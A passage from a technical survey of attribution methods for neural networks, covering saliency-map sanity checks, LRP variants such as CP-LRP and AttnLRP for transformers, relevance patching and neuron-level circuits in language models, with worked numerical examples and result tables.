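They also report that deleting most of the upper weights changed the maps more than randomising them did, and argue that the rank-one theory can't explain this. But the deletion kept only 0.25% of the input neurons in a fully connected layer. Such sparse matrices may violate the theorem's conditions, so the result doesn't refute it. Zheng and colleagues conclude that these maps show which information from the input the network used, rather than how much each pixel contributed. That reading fits the evidence well, but the maps still can't explain why the network preferred one class to another.

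### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test that doesn't require a known correct explanation. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the new heatmaps with the original. A method whose heatmap stays the same cannot be explaining what the network learned. They also randomised individual layers separately. They used Inception v3, trained on photographs, and smaller networks trained on images of digits and clothing.

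| Method | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient, GradCAM | The map changes |
| Gradient×input, integrated gradients | The signs change, but the object stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided GradCAM | The map stays almost the same |

GradCAM scores regions of an image using the last convolutional layer, and Guided GradCAM multiplies its map by the one from guided backpropagation. The methods in the second row multiply by the input, so the object stays visible. A black pixel in a digit image scores zero whatever the weights are, so the outline of the digit appears even with a random gradient. The rank correlation between old and new scores fell to about zero almost as soon as Adebayo and colleagues randomized the top layers, but it stayed well above zero when they ignored the scores' signs.

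In a separate test, guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a digit when networks had been trained to memorise shuffled training labels. An edge detector, which uses no model, also produces pictures similar to some heatmaps, so a heatmap that outlines the object is weak evidence that the method works.

Adebayo and colleagues didn't test LRP or DeepLIFT, which they described as close to gradient×input. That description is reasonable for the ε-rule and for Rescale with a zero baseline, but not for positive-only LRP. When Sixt and colleagues ran the test on these methods, positive-only LRP failed and DeepLIFT passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that DeepLIFT responds to randomised weights. Sixt and colleagues also found a bug in the original code that had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical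 even when the early layers were random. Guided backpropagation still failed when they randomised only the later layers. In *Playing the Network Backward*, the ε-rule's scores after full randomisation had a rank correlation with the originals of 0.341 on VGG-16. On ResNet-50 the correlation was 0.250, about the same as for integrated gradients. These correlations ignore the signs of the scores, which makes maps look more alike.

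### The reply from LRP's developers

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), most of whom had helped to develop LRP, objected to using the test to rank methods. They found that guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did badly on the test but clearly beat the gradient, gradient×input and integrated gradients when the researchers blurred the highest-scoring regions and measured the drop in the prediction.

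One reason is that noisy methods do well on the test. SSIM depends on how strongly two maps vary together, so a method that returned new random numbers each time would get a nearly perfect result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives gradient-based methods an advantage unrelated to how well they explain the network.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, no choice of upper layers can make that pixel affect the output. In networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, randomising one layer may barely alter the output. On ResNet-34, they found that the logits before and after randomisation were strongly correlated and the LRP map hardly changed.

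Large activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two groups with the same number of neurons feed a randomised neuron, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. By their theorem, if the stronger group's contribution is positive, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of matching it.

They accept that changing the weights should change the explanation. They recommend using the test only to detect whether there is any effect, not to compare methods that both show one.

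The objection to ranking is convincing, but it doesn't justify the positive-only rule, because Sixt and colleagues also changed the class while keeping the network fixed. Some pixels may be irrelevant to every class, which would make the cat and dog maps similar, but not practically identical. The good results from blurring don't show that the rule distinguishes between classes either. As Sixt and colleagues point out, the usual image datasets show one kind of object per picture, so a method can find the important region without making that distinction.

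The outcome of the test also depends on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), the images contained several objects, and networks were trained to classify different ones. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, so it passed. But training for another task changes the lower layers too, so the method could still fail to distinguish classes within one network.

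### Subtracting another class

Contrastive LRP, which Gu and colleagues introduced, computes a second map for everything except the target class and subtracts it:

R_contrastive = max(0, R_target − R_other)

They compute R_other by either spreading the target's score evenly over the other classes or reversing the signs of the target's weights in the last layer. Subtracting R_other removes what the maps share.

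Spreading the score evenly can also cause errors. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) gives an example in which the penalty from two other classes cancels the relevance of the correct feature, so another feature gets the credit.

Sixt and colleagues object that subtraction doesn't stop the maps from converging. In the 2×2 example, the gap is 0.4 after one layer and 0.0007 after eight. Contrastive LRP would display the small gap that remains, and scaling can make it look as clear as a large one.

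A related fix is to explain the difference between two logits, such as cat minus dog. Whether this helps depends on the rule. Under the basic rule, the result is the difference between the two maps. Under the positive-only rule, one could merge the two outputs into a single neuron whose weights are the cat weights minus the dog weights. The rule would then drop the negative weights, and the layers below would still push the scores towards the same pattern.

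Keeping negative contributions in some layers helps only partly. Sixt and colleagues combined the basic rule in fully connected layers with the αβ-rule in convolutional layers. On VGG-16, changing the class could strengthen or weaken whole regions of the heatmap, but not change which details stood out within them. On ResNet-50, the combination did not prevent convergence across the whole image.

A rule that keeps signs can also fail if the network is rewritten first. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) splits a network into monotone parts, in which raising an activation never lowers the output, and applies the ε-rule to them. When the last three fully connected layers of VGG-16 were randomised, the new scores still had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the original ones. The paper attributes this to shrinking gradients. Another possible cause, based on the rank-one argument, is that the derivatives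 in a monotone network cannot be negative.

### Transformers

The rank-one argument depends on the signs of the matrices, so it could apply to transformers as well. Skip connections, which transformers also have, slow the convergence. If half of the relevance in the 2×2 example bypassed each layer, the gap would be multiplied by 0.7 per layer instead of 0.4, and would still be 0.058 after eight layers. But the positive-only rule still converged on ResNet-50, which has skip connections.

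Attention rollout, a popular way to explain transformers, multiplies the attention weights of successive layers. *Attention Guided CAM* (2024) criticises it for giving the same map for every class. This happens because rollout leaves out the part of the network that produces the class scores. *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* (2023) adds class information by using the gradient of the target logit, and reports maps that separate the target from objects of other classes.

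The result of a randomisation test on a transformer can depend on how similarity is measured. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the map built into an image transformer still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original map after full randomisation, but the overlap between their top tenth of patches was 0.109, about chance level. Cosine similarity is almost automatically high between smooth maps without negative scores.

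To check whether LRP distinguishes classes in a transformer, one can explain two outputs of the unchanged network and compare the scores. This is more direct than randomising the weights and takes only one extra backward pass. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) includes such a comparison among its measures and covers both convolutional networks and a transformer.

For language models, *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) explains the difference between the logits of a wrong token and a plausible alternative. It uses AttnLRP, a set of LRP rules for transformers. Many words in a prompt raise both logits, for example by making any noun more likely. Subtracting one logit from the other removes this shared effect.

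## Attention, normalisation and gating in transformers

The rules in the earlier sections divide a neuron's score among the terms of a weighted sum. Transformers contain many such sums, but they also multiply activations by each other and divide them by quantities that depend on the input.

In an attention head, every position in the text produces a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. The attention score between two positions measures how well the query of one matches the key of the other. As described earlier, a softmax turns these scores into weights, which the head uses to average the values:

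A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), O = AV

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, and d is the length of a key.

Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) subtracts the mean from a list of activations and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm only divides by their root mean square. Both divisors depend on the input, so canonization cannot merge these layers into a linear layer as it does with batch normalisation.

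Gated units multiply the outputs of two linear layers, as in SiLU(W₁x) · W₂x, where SiLU(z) = z · sigmoid(z) is a smooth function similar to the ReLU. The first factor acts as a gate that scales the second. LLaMa 2 uses such units in its feed-forward layers.

### Why gradient×input no longer adds up

Suppose an attention weight of 0.75 multiplies a value of 4, giving an output of 3. The derivative with respect to each factor is the other factor, so gradient×input assigns 3 to each, and the total is 6, twice the output. The basic LRP rule double-counts in the same way if it treats the weight as fixed when scoring the value and the value as fixed when scoring the weight.

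Normalisation makes scores vanish instead. For example, a simplified normaliser that divides a list by its Euclidean length turns (3, 4) into (0.6, 0.8). The goal is to explain the first output, 0.6.

| Method | First input | Second input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 0.384 | −0.384 | 0 |
| Basic rule, divisor fixed at 5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

Doubling both inputs doubles the divisor too and leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient×input scores have to cancel.

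In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) calculated the errors that gradient×input makes in LayerNorm and in attention heads. In LayerNorm, it passes back only a fraction ε/(Var + ε) of the relevance, where Var is the variance of the activations and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the variance is 1 and ε is one millionth, about a millionth of the relevance gets through. In an attention head, the sum of the gradient×input scores exceeds the correct total by twice the covariance between attention scores and values, multiplied by the gradient at the head's output. That covariance is unlikely to be zero, because attention scores and values come from the same activations. On a transformer that classified handwritten digits, the sum of the gradient×input scores was almost anticorrelated with the output it should have equalled.

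### CP-LRP holds the weights and divisors fixed

Ali and colleagues' remedy, CP-LRP (for "conservative propagation"), treats the attention weights as constants during the backward pass. The head is then an ordinary linear layer, and the basic rule applies:

R(x_i) = Σ_j (x_i p_ij / Σ_k x_k p_kj) · R(y_j)

Here p_ij is the weight that output position j gives to input position i. The method also treats LayerNorm's divisor as a constant, which leaves only the linear step of subtracting the mean. In practice, a programmer marks these quantities as constants in the code, so that no gradient flows through them, and then runs gradient×input, which takes no longer than usual.

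They tested the rules on sentiment classifiers by starting from a blank text, restoring the words in order of their scores, and averaging the probability of the correct class over the steps. On film reviews from the SST-2 dataset, this average was 0.847 for gradient×input, 0.855 with the attention rule alone, 0.907 with the LayerNorm rule alone and 0.908 with both. A second test removed the least important words first and measured the error in the logits. The attention rule helped more here than in the first test, as the error was 2.10 for gradient×input, 1.78 with the LayerNorm rule and 1.56 with both. Edin and colleagues' results for Llama-3.2-1B, described earlier, also depended heavily on how the gradient passes through normalisation.

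CP-LRP treats the divisor as fixed, so it ignores any effect an input has through the divisor. In the table above, removing the second input would lower the divisor from 5 to 3 and raise the first output from 0.6 to 1, but CP-LRP gives that input a score of zero.

### AttnLRP scores the weights as well

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) objected that CP-LRP gives queries and keys no relevance. Their method, AttnLRP, sends relevance to both factors of a product and back through the softmax.

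For a product of N factors, each factor gets an equal share of the relevance, R/N. This is also the Shapley value with a baseline of zero, since the product is zero unless every factor is present. In the attention output O = AV, AttnLRP first divides the relevance among the terms of the sum in proportion to their size, then splits each term's share in half:

R(A_ji) = Σ_p A_ji V_ip · R(O_jp) / (2 O_jp + ε)

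The value V_ip receives the same amount from each term. Halving prevents the double counting.

For the softmax, Achtibat and colleagues approximate the function by its slope at the actual input. If z_i is an attention score, s_i its softmax weight and R_i the relevance of that weight, then

R(z_i) = z_i · (R_i − s_i Σ_k R_k)

AttnLRP approximates the softmax with a linear function, which generally differs from the softmax's actual output. It treats the difference as a hidden bias that absorbs relevance, and argues that a softmax needs this bias because it outputs 1/N for each of N positions even when all the scores are zero.

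The division in LayerNorm and RMSNorm passes relevance back unchanged, which is in effect CP-LRP's rule. Nonlinearities with a single input also pass back exactly the relevance they receive. Gradient×input doesn't do this for the GELU, a common smooth nonlinearity. For an input of 1, a GELU outputs 0.84 and has a slope of 1.08, so gradient×input passes back about 29% more relevance than the unit received. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early versions of LRP for transformers used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks.

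An attention head with two positions shows how the methods differ. The query is 1, the keys are ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and 0, and the values are 4 and 0. The attention scores are 1.10 and 0, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is 3. None of the methods gives any credit to the second position's key or value, which are both zero.

| Method | First value | Query | First key | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
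| Gradient×input | 3 | 0.824 | 0.824 | 4.648 |
| CP-LRP | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5 | 0.206 | 0.206 | 1.912 |
| Leave-one-out | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

AttnLRP splits the output of 3 into 1.5 for the value and 1.5 for the weight. The softmax rule then assigns the first attention score a relevance of 1.10 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1.5) ≈ 0.412, which the query and key share equally. The hidden bias absorbs the remaining 1.088, so the relevances of the query, key and value add up to less than the output.

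AttnLRP's softmax rule has two problems discussed in earlier sections. It has a hidden zero baseline, like gradient×input, so adding 1 to both attention scores changes their relevance from 0.412 and 0 to 0.787 and −0.375, even though the attention weights stay the same. The rule also saturates, so attention scores get very little relevance when a head puts nearly all its weight on one position. If the first key were 10, its weight would be nearly 1 and the output nearly 4. The attention score would then get a relevance of about 0.001, although setting the query to zero would halve the output.

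It is hard to keep the softmax from absorbing relevance. Earlier methods forced it to conserve relevance, either by spreading the bias evenly over the attention scores or by passing each weight's relevance straight to its score. An attention score of zero can then receive relevance, and the next step divides by that zero. On a question about Mount Everest for LLaMa 2-7b, both methods produced relevance scores with magnitudes of up to 10¹⁵, while those from AttnLRP and CP-LRP stayed between −4 and 4.

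Achtibat and colleagues present the AttnLRP rules as cases of deep Taylor decomposition. They expand the softmax around the actual input and the normaliser around zero, but Sixt and Landgraf objected that a free choice of reference points can justify almost any rule. Expanding the normaliser around zero leaves each output with only one input. If that input is also assigned the bias, it gets all the relevance whatever its slope, so the expansion adds little. The case for AttnLRP therefore depends on its performance in tests.

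Like CP-LRP, it can run as gradient×input with altered derivatives. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) does this to score the inputs of forecasting models in one backward pass. It averages the size of the scores over many examples and uses the result in place of the average squared derivative. The two can rank inputs differently, since the scores also depend on how large each input is.

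### The original evaluation of AttnLRP

In 2024 Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with other methods on an image transformer and three language models. For the image model and LLaMa 2, they removed parts of the input in order of score, once starting with the lowest and once with the highest, and measured the area between the two output curves, where a larger area is better. For the other two models, they counted how often the highest-scoring token was inside the marked answer to a question.

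| Method | ViT-B-16, photographs | LLaMa 2-7b, film reviews | LLaMa 2-7b, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7b, answers | Flan-T5-XL, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Attention rollout weighted by gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

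AttnLRP came first or tied for first in every column. Most of its lead over CP-LRP on photographs came from using the γ-rule in the image model's linear layers, not from its handling of the softmax. When CP-LRP used the γ-rule too, its result rose from 2.53 to 6.06. Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax in image models when speed matters.

In the language models, the attention rules did improve the results, and so did the rules for other products. With CP-LRP on Mixtral, the highest-scoring token was in the answer 50% of the time. The new attention rules raised this to 70%, and then splitting the product in the gated units raised it to 78%. Mixtral also has routing layers, which use a softmax to decide how much each of several sub-networks contributes, and scoring these raised the figure to 96%. Ali and colleagues had not written rules for gates or routing, so Achtibat and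 colleagues extended CP-LRP to both by treating the gates as constants. Part of the gap is therefore between the new rules and a version of CP-LRP that Achtibat and colleagues built themselves.

The question-answering test assumes that a model relies on the words of the answer, which the AttnLRP paper acknowledges isn't entirely accurate. The ranking also depends on the measure. On Mixtral, a perturbation method called AtMan overlapped with the marked answer more than AttnLRP did (0.83 to 0.72) when the comparison used all the positive scores instead of only the highest one.

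AttnLRP needs more memory than methods that only run the model forwards. Four 40-gigabyte GPUs could not hold the backward pass for a 70-billion-parameter model on a 4,096-token text.

### Credit for position

Attention by itself ignores word order, so transformers add information about position. Some add a position vector to each word's vector at the input. LLaMA and many other models use rotary encodings, which rotate every query and key by an angle that depends on its position. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing methods, including AttnLRP, lose the relevance of positional encodings.

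When word and position vectors are added, the method uses the ε-rule to split relevance between them. If the word contributes 3 to an input component and the position contributes 1, and the component's relevance is 8, the position gets 2. For rotary encodings, the method treats the rotation as one factor of a product, so the rotation gets half the relevance of the rotated query plus half that of the rotated key. The method keeps each layer's position scores separate, drops the negative parts of both word and position scores, and adds up the rest for each token.

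They measured how far the logits were from their original values as the highest-scoring words returned to an empty text. Lower is better.

| Model and task | AttnLRP | Position scores alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa 2-7B, film reviews | 7.63 | 6.79 | 6.52 |
| Tiny-LLaMa, film reviews | 8.07 | 3.92 | 4.92 |
| LLaMa 3-8B, multiple choice | 66.4 | 61.0 | 61.3 |
| LLaMa 3-8B, next token | 41.7 | 40.5 | 40.5 |

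The combined method reduced the error by 14.5%, 39%, 7.7% and 3%. The paper's text gives 51.41% for Tiny-LLaMa, but that figure is for position scores alone. When Bakish and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring words first, the error on Tiny-LLaMa rose from 4.03 to 4.08. On image transformers, the method clearly improved the results when they removed the least relevant patches first, but it did worse than AttnLRP in half the comparisons when they removed the most relevant patches first.

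Position alone does surprisingly well, perhaps because a rotary position's score consists of half the query and key relevance at that position, so it also reflects which tokens the model attended to and which did the attending. A high score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the token's place in the sentence mattered. When the scores were combined without separate positive totals for each layer, the method did worse than AttnLRP on three of the four measures for LLaMa 2-7B.

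### The same product with different brackets

A known weakness of rule-based methods is that their scores can depend on how a network is written. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, October 2025) showed that AttnLRP's equal split has this weakness even without a ReLU or a normalisation layer. Its example is y = x_1x_2x_3 at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24.

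| Calculation | Score of x_1 | Score of x_2 | Score of x_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, (x_1x_2)x_3 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal split, x_1(x_2x_3) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 |

With the first bracketing, x_3 gets 12, and x_1 and x_2 get 6 each. The second bracketing swaps the scores of x_1 and x_3, although the function is the same. The intermediate products of 6 and 12 don't affect the split. Achtibat and colleagues' rule for N factors would give each factor 8 if it were applied to the whole product at once, so the problem comes from applying the rule in two steps.

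Some efficient transformers use linear attention, which has no softmax between its two multiplications, so a program can compute either (QKᵀ)V or Q(KᵀV). AttnLRP gives half the relevance to V and a quarter each to Q and K in the first order, but half to Q and a quarter each to K and V in the second. You et al. trained a one-layer linear-attention network on handwritten digits to 85% accuracy and computed its attribution scores in both orders with the same weights. Integrated gradients and leave-one-out each gave identical scores in both orders. AttnLRP's two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.79 with each other, and their correlations with leave-one-out were 0.07 and −0.07.

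Integrated gradients gives the same scores to equal functions, but its correlation with leave-one-out in this network was −0.37, so that property doesn't make a method agree with leave-one-out. These correlations need some caution because You et al. divided each set of scores by its sum, which reverses the sign of every score when the sum is negative.

In standard attention, the softmax separates the two multiplications, so they can't be reordered. You et al. concede that their test therefore does not apply directly. The equal split is still somewhat arbitrary in a standard head, since a value gets half the relevance only because it is one multiplication away from the output. They suggest treating larger blocks of the attention layer as one operation, as canonization does for batch normalisation, but they haven't built such a rule.

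*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the individual operations that software records during the forward pass, to avoid writing rules for each architecture. When an operation cannot yet pass on its relevance, the algorithm sends back a placeholder, called a promise, and fills it in later. This approach makes LRP easier to use on new models, but the relevance scores still depend on how the multiplications are bracketed, because the software records them in the order the program performed them.

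### Does scoring the softmax help?

You and colleagues also compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP on BERT, a 12-layer language model from 2018. They trained it to classify the sentiment of film reviews from two datasets: SST, which contains single sentences, and IMDB, which contains longer reviews. For each method, they calculated the correlation between its scores and leave-one-out scores, and the difference between removal curves.

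| Method | SST, correlation | SST, removal | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

On SST, CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP did, but AttnLRP was slightly ahead on the removal curves. On IMDB, the two methods' correlations with leave-one-out were practically equal, and CP-LRP was ahead on the removal curves. Leave-one-out did worse than both methods on the removal curves, and much worse on IMDB. It measures the effect of removing one word, whereas the curves measure the effect of removing many, and long reviews are repetitive. Agreement with leave-one-out is therefore a reason to prefer CP-LRP only for predicting the effect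 of single removals.

You et al. attribute AttnLRP's lower correlation to the softmax rule, for two reasons. When all the scores are equal, the softmax still produces equal weights by default, and the rule may assign relevance to inputs that had no particular effect. When the scores are large but similar, the softmax's local slope poorly predicts the effect of removing one of them.

To locate the error, they switched BERT's layers from AttnLRP's treatment of attention to CP-LRP's, one at a time and in groups. Agreement with leave-one-out improved most when they switched the middle and later layers. On SST, switching a single layer helped most around the sixth and tenth layers.

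Switching from AttnLRP to CP-LRP stops relevance from going through the softmax and also gives the values all of the relevance instead of half. Under AttnLRP, a path through the values of six attention layers keeps only 1/64 of the relevance it would have under CP-LRP, while a path that bypasses those layers through skip connections keeps all of its relevance. The halving alone could lower the correlation. You et al. acknowledge that the gap reflects both changes. One could separate them by treating the attention weights as constants while still halving the relevance of the values.

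The results conflict with those of Achtibat and colleagues, who found that the attention rules alone raised the removal result for LLaMa 2 on IMDB from 1.72 to 2.09. The two studies used different models and may also have removed words differently. Achtibat and colleagues set a word's vector to zero, whereas You and colleagues computed leave-one-out scores by hiding the word from the attention layers. BERT is also small and old by current standards. In 2026 AttnLRP remains in use for language models, as in the contrastive method at the end of the previous section. Neither that paper's use of it nor You and colleagues' tests settle which treatment of the softmax is better for large models.

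### What fixed weights leave out

Suppose a prompt reads "Apples cost 4, pears cost 7. The price of pears is", and the model continues with 7. A head at the last position might find the answer by matching a query about pears with the key at the 7, and then copy the value from there. CP-LRP assigns relevance to the value and exactly zero to the query and key. Asking about apples would have changed the answer to 4, so the scores leave out why the head attended to the 7.

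CP-LRP can still give the word "pears" a score, because the word also supplies values to other heads and its activations travel along skip connections. But the score omits the word's role in directing attention. That role is probably small in sentiment classification, where a word like "dreadful" matters mostly for its own content, so the good correlation on SST may not carry over to tasks that involve looking things up.

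An example from Achtibat and colleagues shows that the effects of holding attention weights fixed are hard to predict. They asked Mixtral which country Normandy is in and gave it a passage that contained the answer. AttnLRP gave its highest score to "France", while CP-LRP gave its highest to "Normandy", although one would expect a method that follows only the values to favour the copied word, "France". CP-LRP also held Mixtral's gates and routing weights fixed, so the attention weights may not be the cause.

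The omission also matters for audits. Ali and colleagues used CP-LRP to look for gender bias in a sentiment classifier based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They found no consistent difference between male and female names in film reviews. Names such as "lee" and "barry" pushed the prediction most strongly towards positive, and "chan", "castro" and "saddam hussein" towards negative. These scores measure only what a name contributes through its value vectors. If a name instead changed the attention weight on the word "brilliant", CP-LRP would attribute the effect to "brilliant". Replacing the name and running the classifier again would detect both effects.

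## Scoring internal neurons of language models

On its way from the output to the input, a backward pass computes a score for every hidden neuron, and it can stop there. In the two-neuron network of the first section, h_1 had a score of 6 and h_2 a score of −1 before the division reached the inputs. In LRP, a hidden neuron's relevance is its activation multiplied by a propagation coefficient ρ, which collects what the layers above pass back:

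R = a · ρ

For h_1, the activation is 3 and ρ is 2, its weight in the output.

Researchers use such scores to find the parts of a language model that produce a particular behaviour. A part can be an attention head, a whole feed-forward layer (or MLP, for multilayer perceptron) or a single neuron. All of these contribute to the residual stream, the list of activations that the skip connections carry from layer to layer at each token position.

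### Activation patching, attribution patching and RelP

Activation patching measures a component's effect by experiment, using two prompts. In the first, "After John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary". In the second, the names change places, so the right continuation is "John". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt but overwrites the activation n of one component with its value from the second. The score is the resulting change in a metric L, such as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John":

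c(n) = L(first prompt, with n replaced) − L(first prompt)

If the metric is normally 4 and drops to 1 after the replacement, the component's score is −3. Each component needs its own forward pass, so researchers often use an estimate instead. Attribution patching multiplies the change in the activation by the gradient on the first prompt:

c(n) ≈ (n_second − n_first) · ∂L/∂n

Computing this estimate for all components takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Apart from the sign, it is gradient×input with the second prompt as the baseline, and it fails in the same way when the gradient saturates.

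Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, put the LRP coefficient in place of the gradient:

c(n) ≈ (n_second − n_first) · ρ

This method is called relevance patching, or RelP. It takes the same number of passes as attribution patching. In practice, ρ is a gradient computed with quantities such as the normalisation divisors held constant, following the transformer rules from the previous section.

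### Why RelP scores need not add up

LRP can conserve relevance within a single run because it multiplies each coefficient by an activation from the same run. RelP multiplies the coefficients from the first run by the difference between two runs. Its scores would add up to the true change in the output if the coefficients were the same on the second prompt, but the divisors and gates generally differ there. DeepLIFT avoids this mismatch by calculating its multipliers from both runs.

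In the simplified normaliser from the previous section, for example, activations of (3, 4) give a first output of 0.6, and the gradients of that output are 0.128 and −0.096. RelP treats the divisor as fixed at 5, so its coefficients are 0.2 and 0.

| Activations on second prompt | True change in output | Attribution patching, sum | RelP, sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4) | −0.6 | −0.384 | −0.6 |
| (6, 8) | 0 | 0 | +0.6 |

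In the first row, the output drops to zero whatever the divisor is, so holding the divisor fixed causes no error. In the second row, the divisor doubles with the activations, but RelP treats it as fixed.

Scores from exact activation patching don't necessarily add up either. In the second row, replacing only the first activation raises the output by 0.232, and replacing only the second lowers it by 0.249. It is therefore fairer to test whether RelP predicts the result of patching each component separately.

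### The test on indirect objects

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues ran that test on 100 pairs of prompts like the one about John and Mary. They scored the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs in eight models, and correlated each method's scores with those from activation patching.

| Model | MLP, attribution patching | MLP, RelP | Attention, attribution patching | Attention, RelP | Residual stream, attribution patching | Residual stream, RelP |
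|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
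| Gemma2-2B | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.77 |

RelP did better than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The largest gain was for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, where the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. On attention outputs, the two methods were within 0.04 of each other in six of the eight models, and attribution patching was slightly ahead in GPT-2 Small. Attribution patching already did well on attention outputs in most models, so RelP had little room to improve. RelP also let the ordinary gradient flow through the attention weights in this test, although LRP has rules for attention.

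Neel Nanda, who introduced attribution patching and co-wrote the RelP paper, had earlier suggested that attribution patching fails in the residual stream because the activations there are large and the normalisation that follows makes a linear estimate of such a big change unreliable. Freezing the normalisation's divisor removes that source of error, which is consistent with the large improvement.

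RelP's correlations were only 0.55 to 0.62 on Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the test. The test included only one model of that size, so it is unclear whether size is the cause. It also used a single task with a fixed sentence pattern, and the researchers summed the scores over all entries of an output. The test therefore shows that RelP can find important layers at particular token positions, but it doesn't evaluate scores for single neurons.

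### Circuits and how to measure them

A circuit is a small set of components responsible for a behaviour, together with the connections between them. To find one, researchers can score all the components and keep the highest-scoring ones.

They then check the circuit by running the model with everything else disabled. In mean ablation, each disabled component outputs its average activation over a dataset. Let m(C) be the metric with only the circuit C active, m(M) the metric for the full model, and m(∅) the metric with all components disabled. Then

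faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Completeness is the same fraction as faithfulness, but computed with the circuit disabled and everything else active. Suppose the metric is 5 for the full model and 1 with everything disabled. If the circuit alone gives 4.6, its faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. If the rest of the model without the circuit gives 1.2, completeness is (1.2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.05. An ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

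Completeness here measures how much of the behaviour remains without the circuit, so lower is better. It is unrelated to whether attribution scores add up to the quantity explained.

### About 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for circuits of individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The task was subject-verb agreement. For example, "The secretaries near the cars" should continue with "have" rather than "has". Prompts came in pairs, and the second prompt changed whether the subject was singular or plural. For each of four sentence patterns, they found a circuit using 300 pairs and tested it on 40 others. The metric was the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the other form.

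An MLP computes a long list of activations, then multiplies it by a matrix to produce a shorter list of outputs. Circuits that used the activations as neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits that used the outputs.

A likely reason, which Arora and colleagues offer as a hypothesis, is that the nonlinearity acts on each activation separately, which encourages the network to give single activations their own roles. The outputs are weighted sums of these activations, and nothing in the architecture favours a particular way of dividing them into entries. Arora and colleagues also found that the activations' scores varied more than the outputs' scores and included more very high ones, so fewer activations make up the same total. The activations' advantage over outputs also appeared in two Gemma 2 models.

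The neurons were scored first with integrated gradients and then with RelP. RelP gave better circuits in nearly every setting and needed one backward pass, while integrated gradients used ten. About 200 MLP activations were enough for almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, counting the same neuron at two token positions as two activations.

The paper's version of integrated gradients moves a neuron's activation in a straight line between its values on the two prompts. Conductance, which the paper describes as arguably the most principled version for hidden neurons, follows the path the activation takes as the input changes. The result therefore doesn't show that RelP would beat conductance, or integrated gradients with more steps.

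### A second prompt or zero as the baseline

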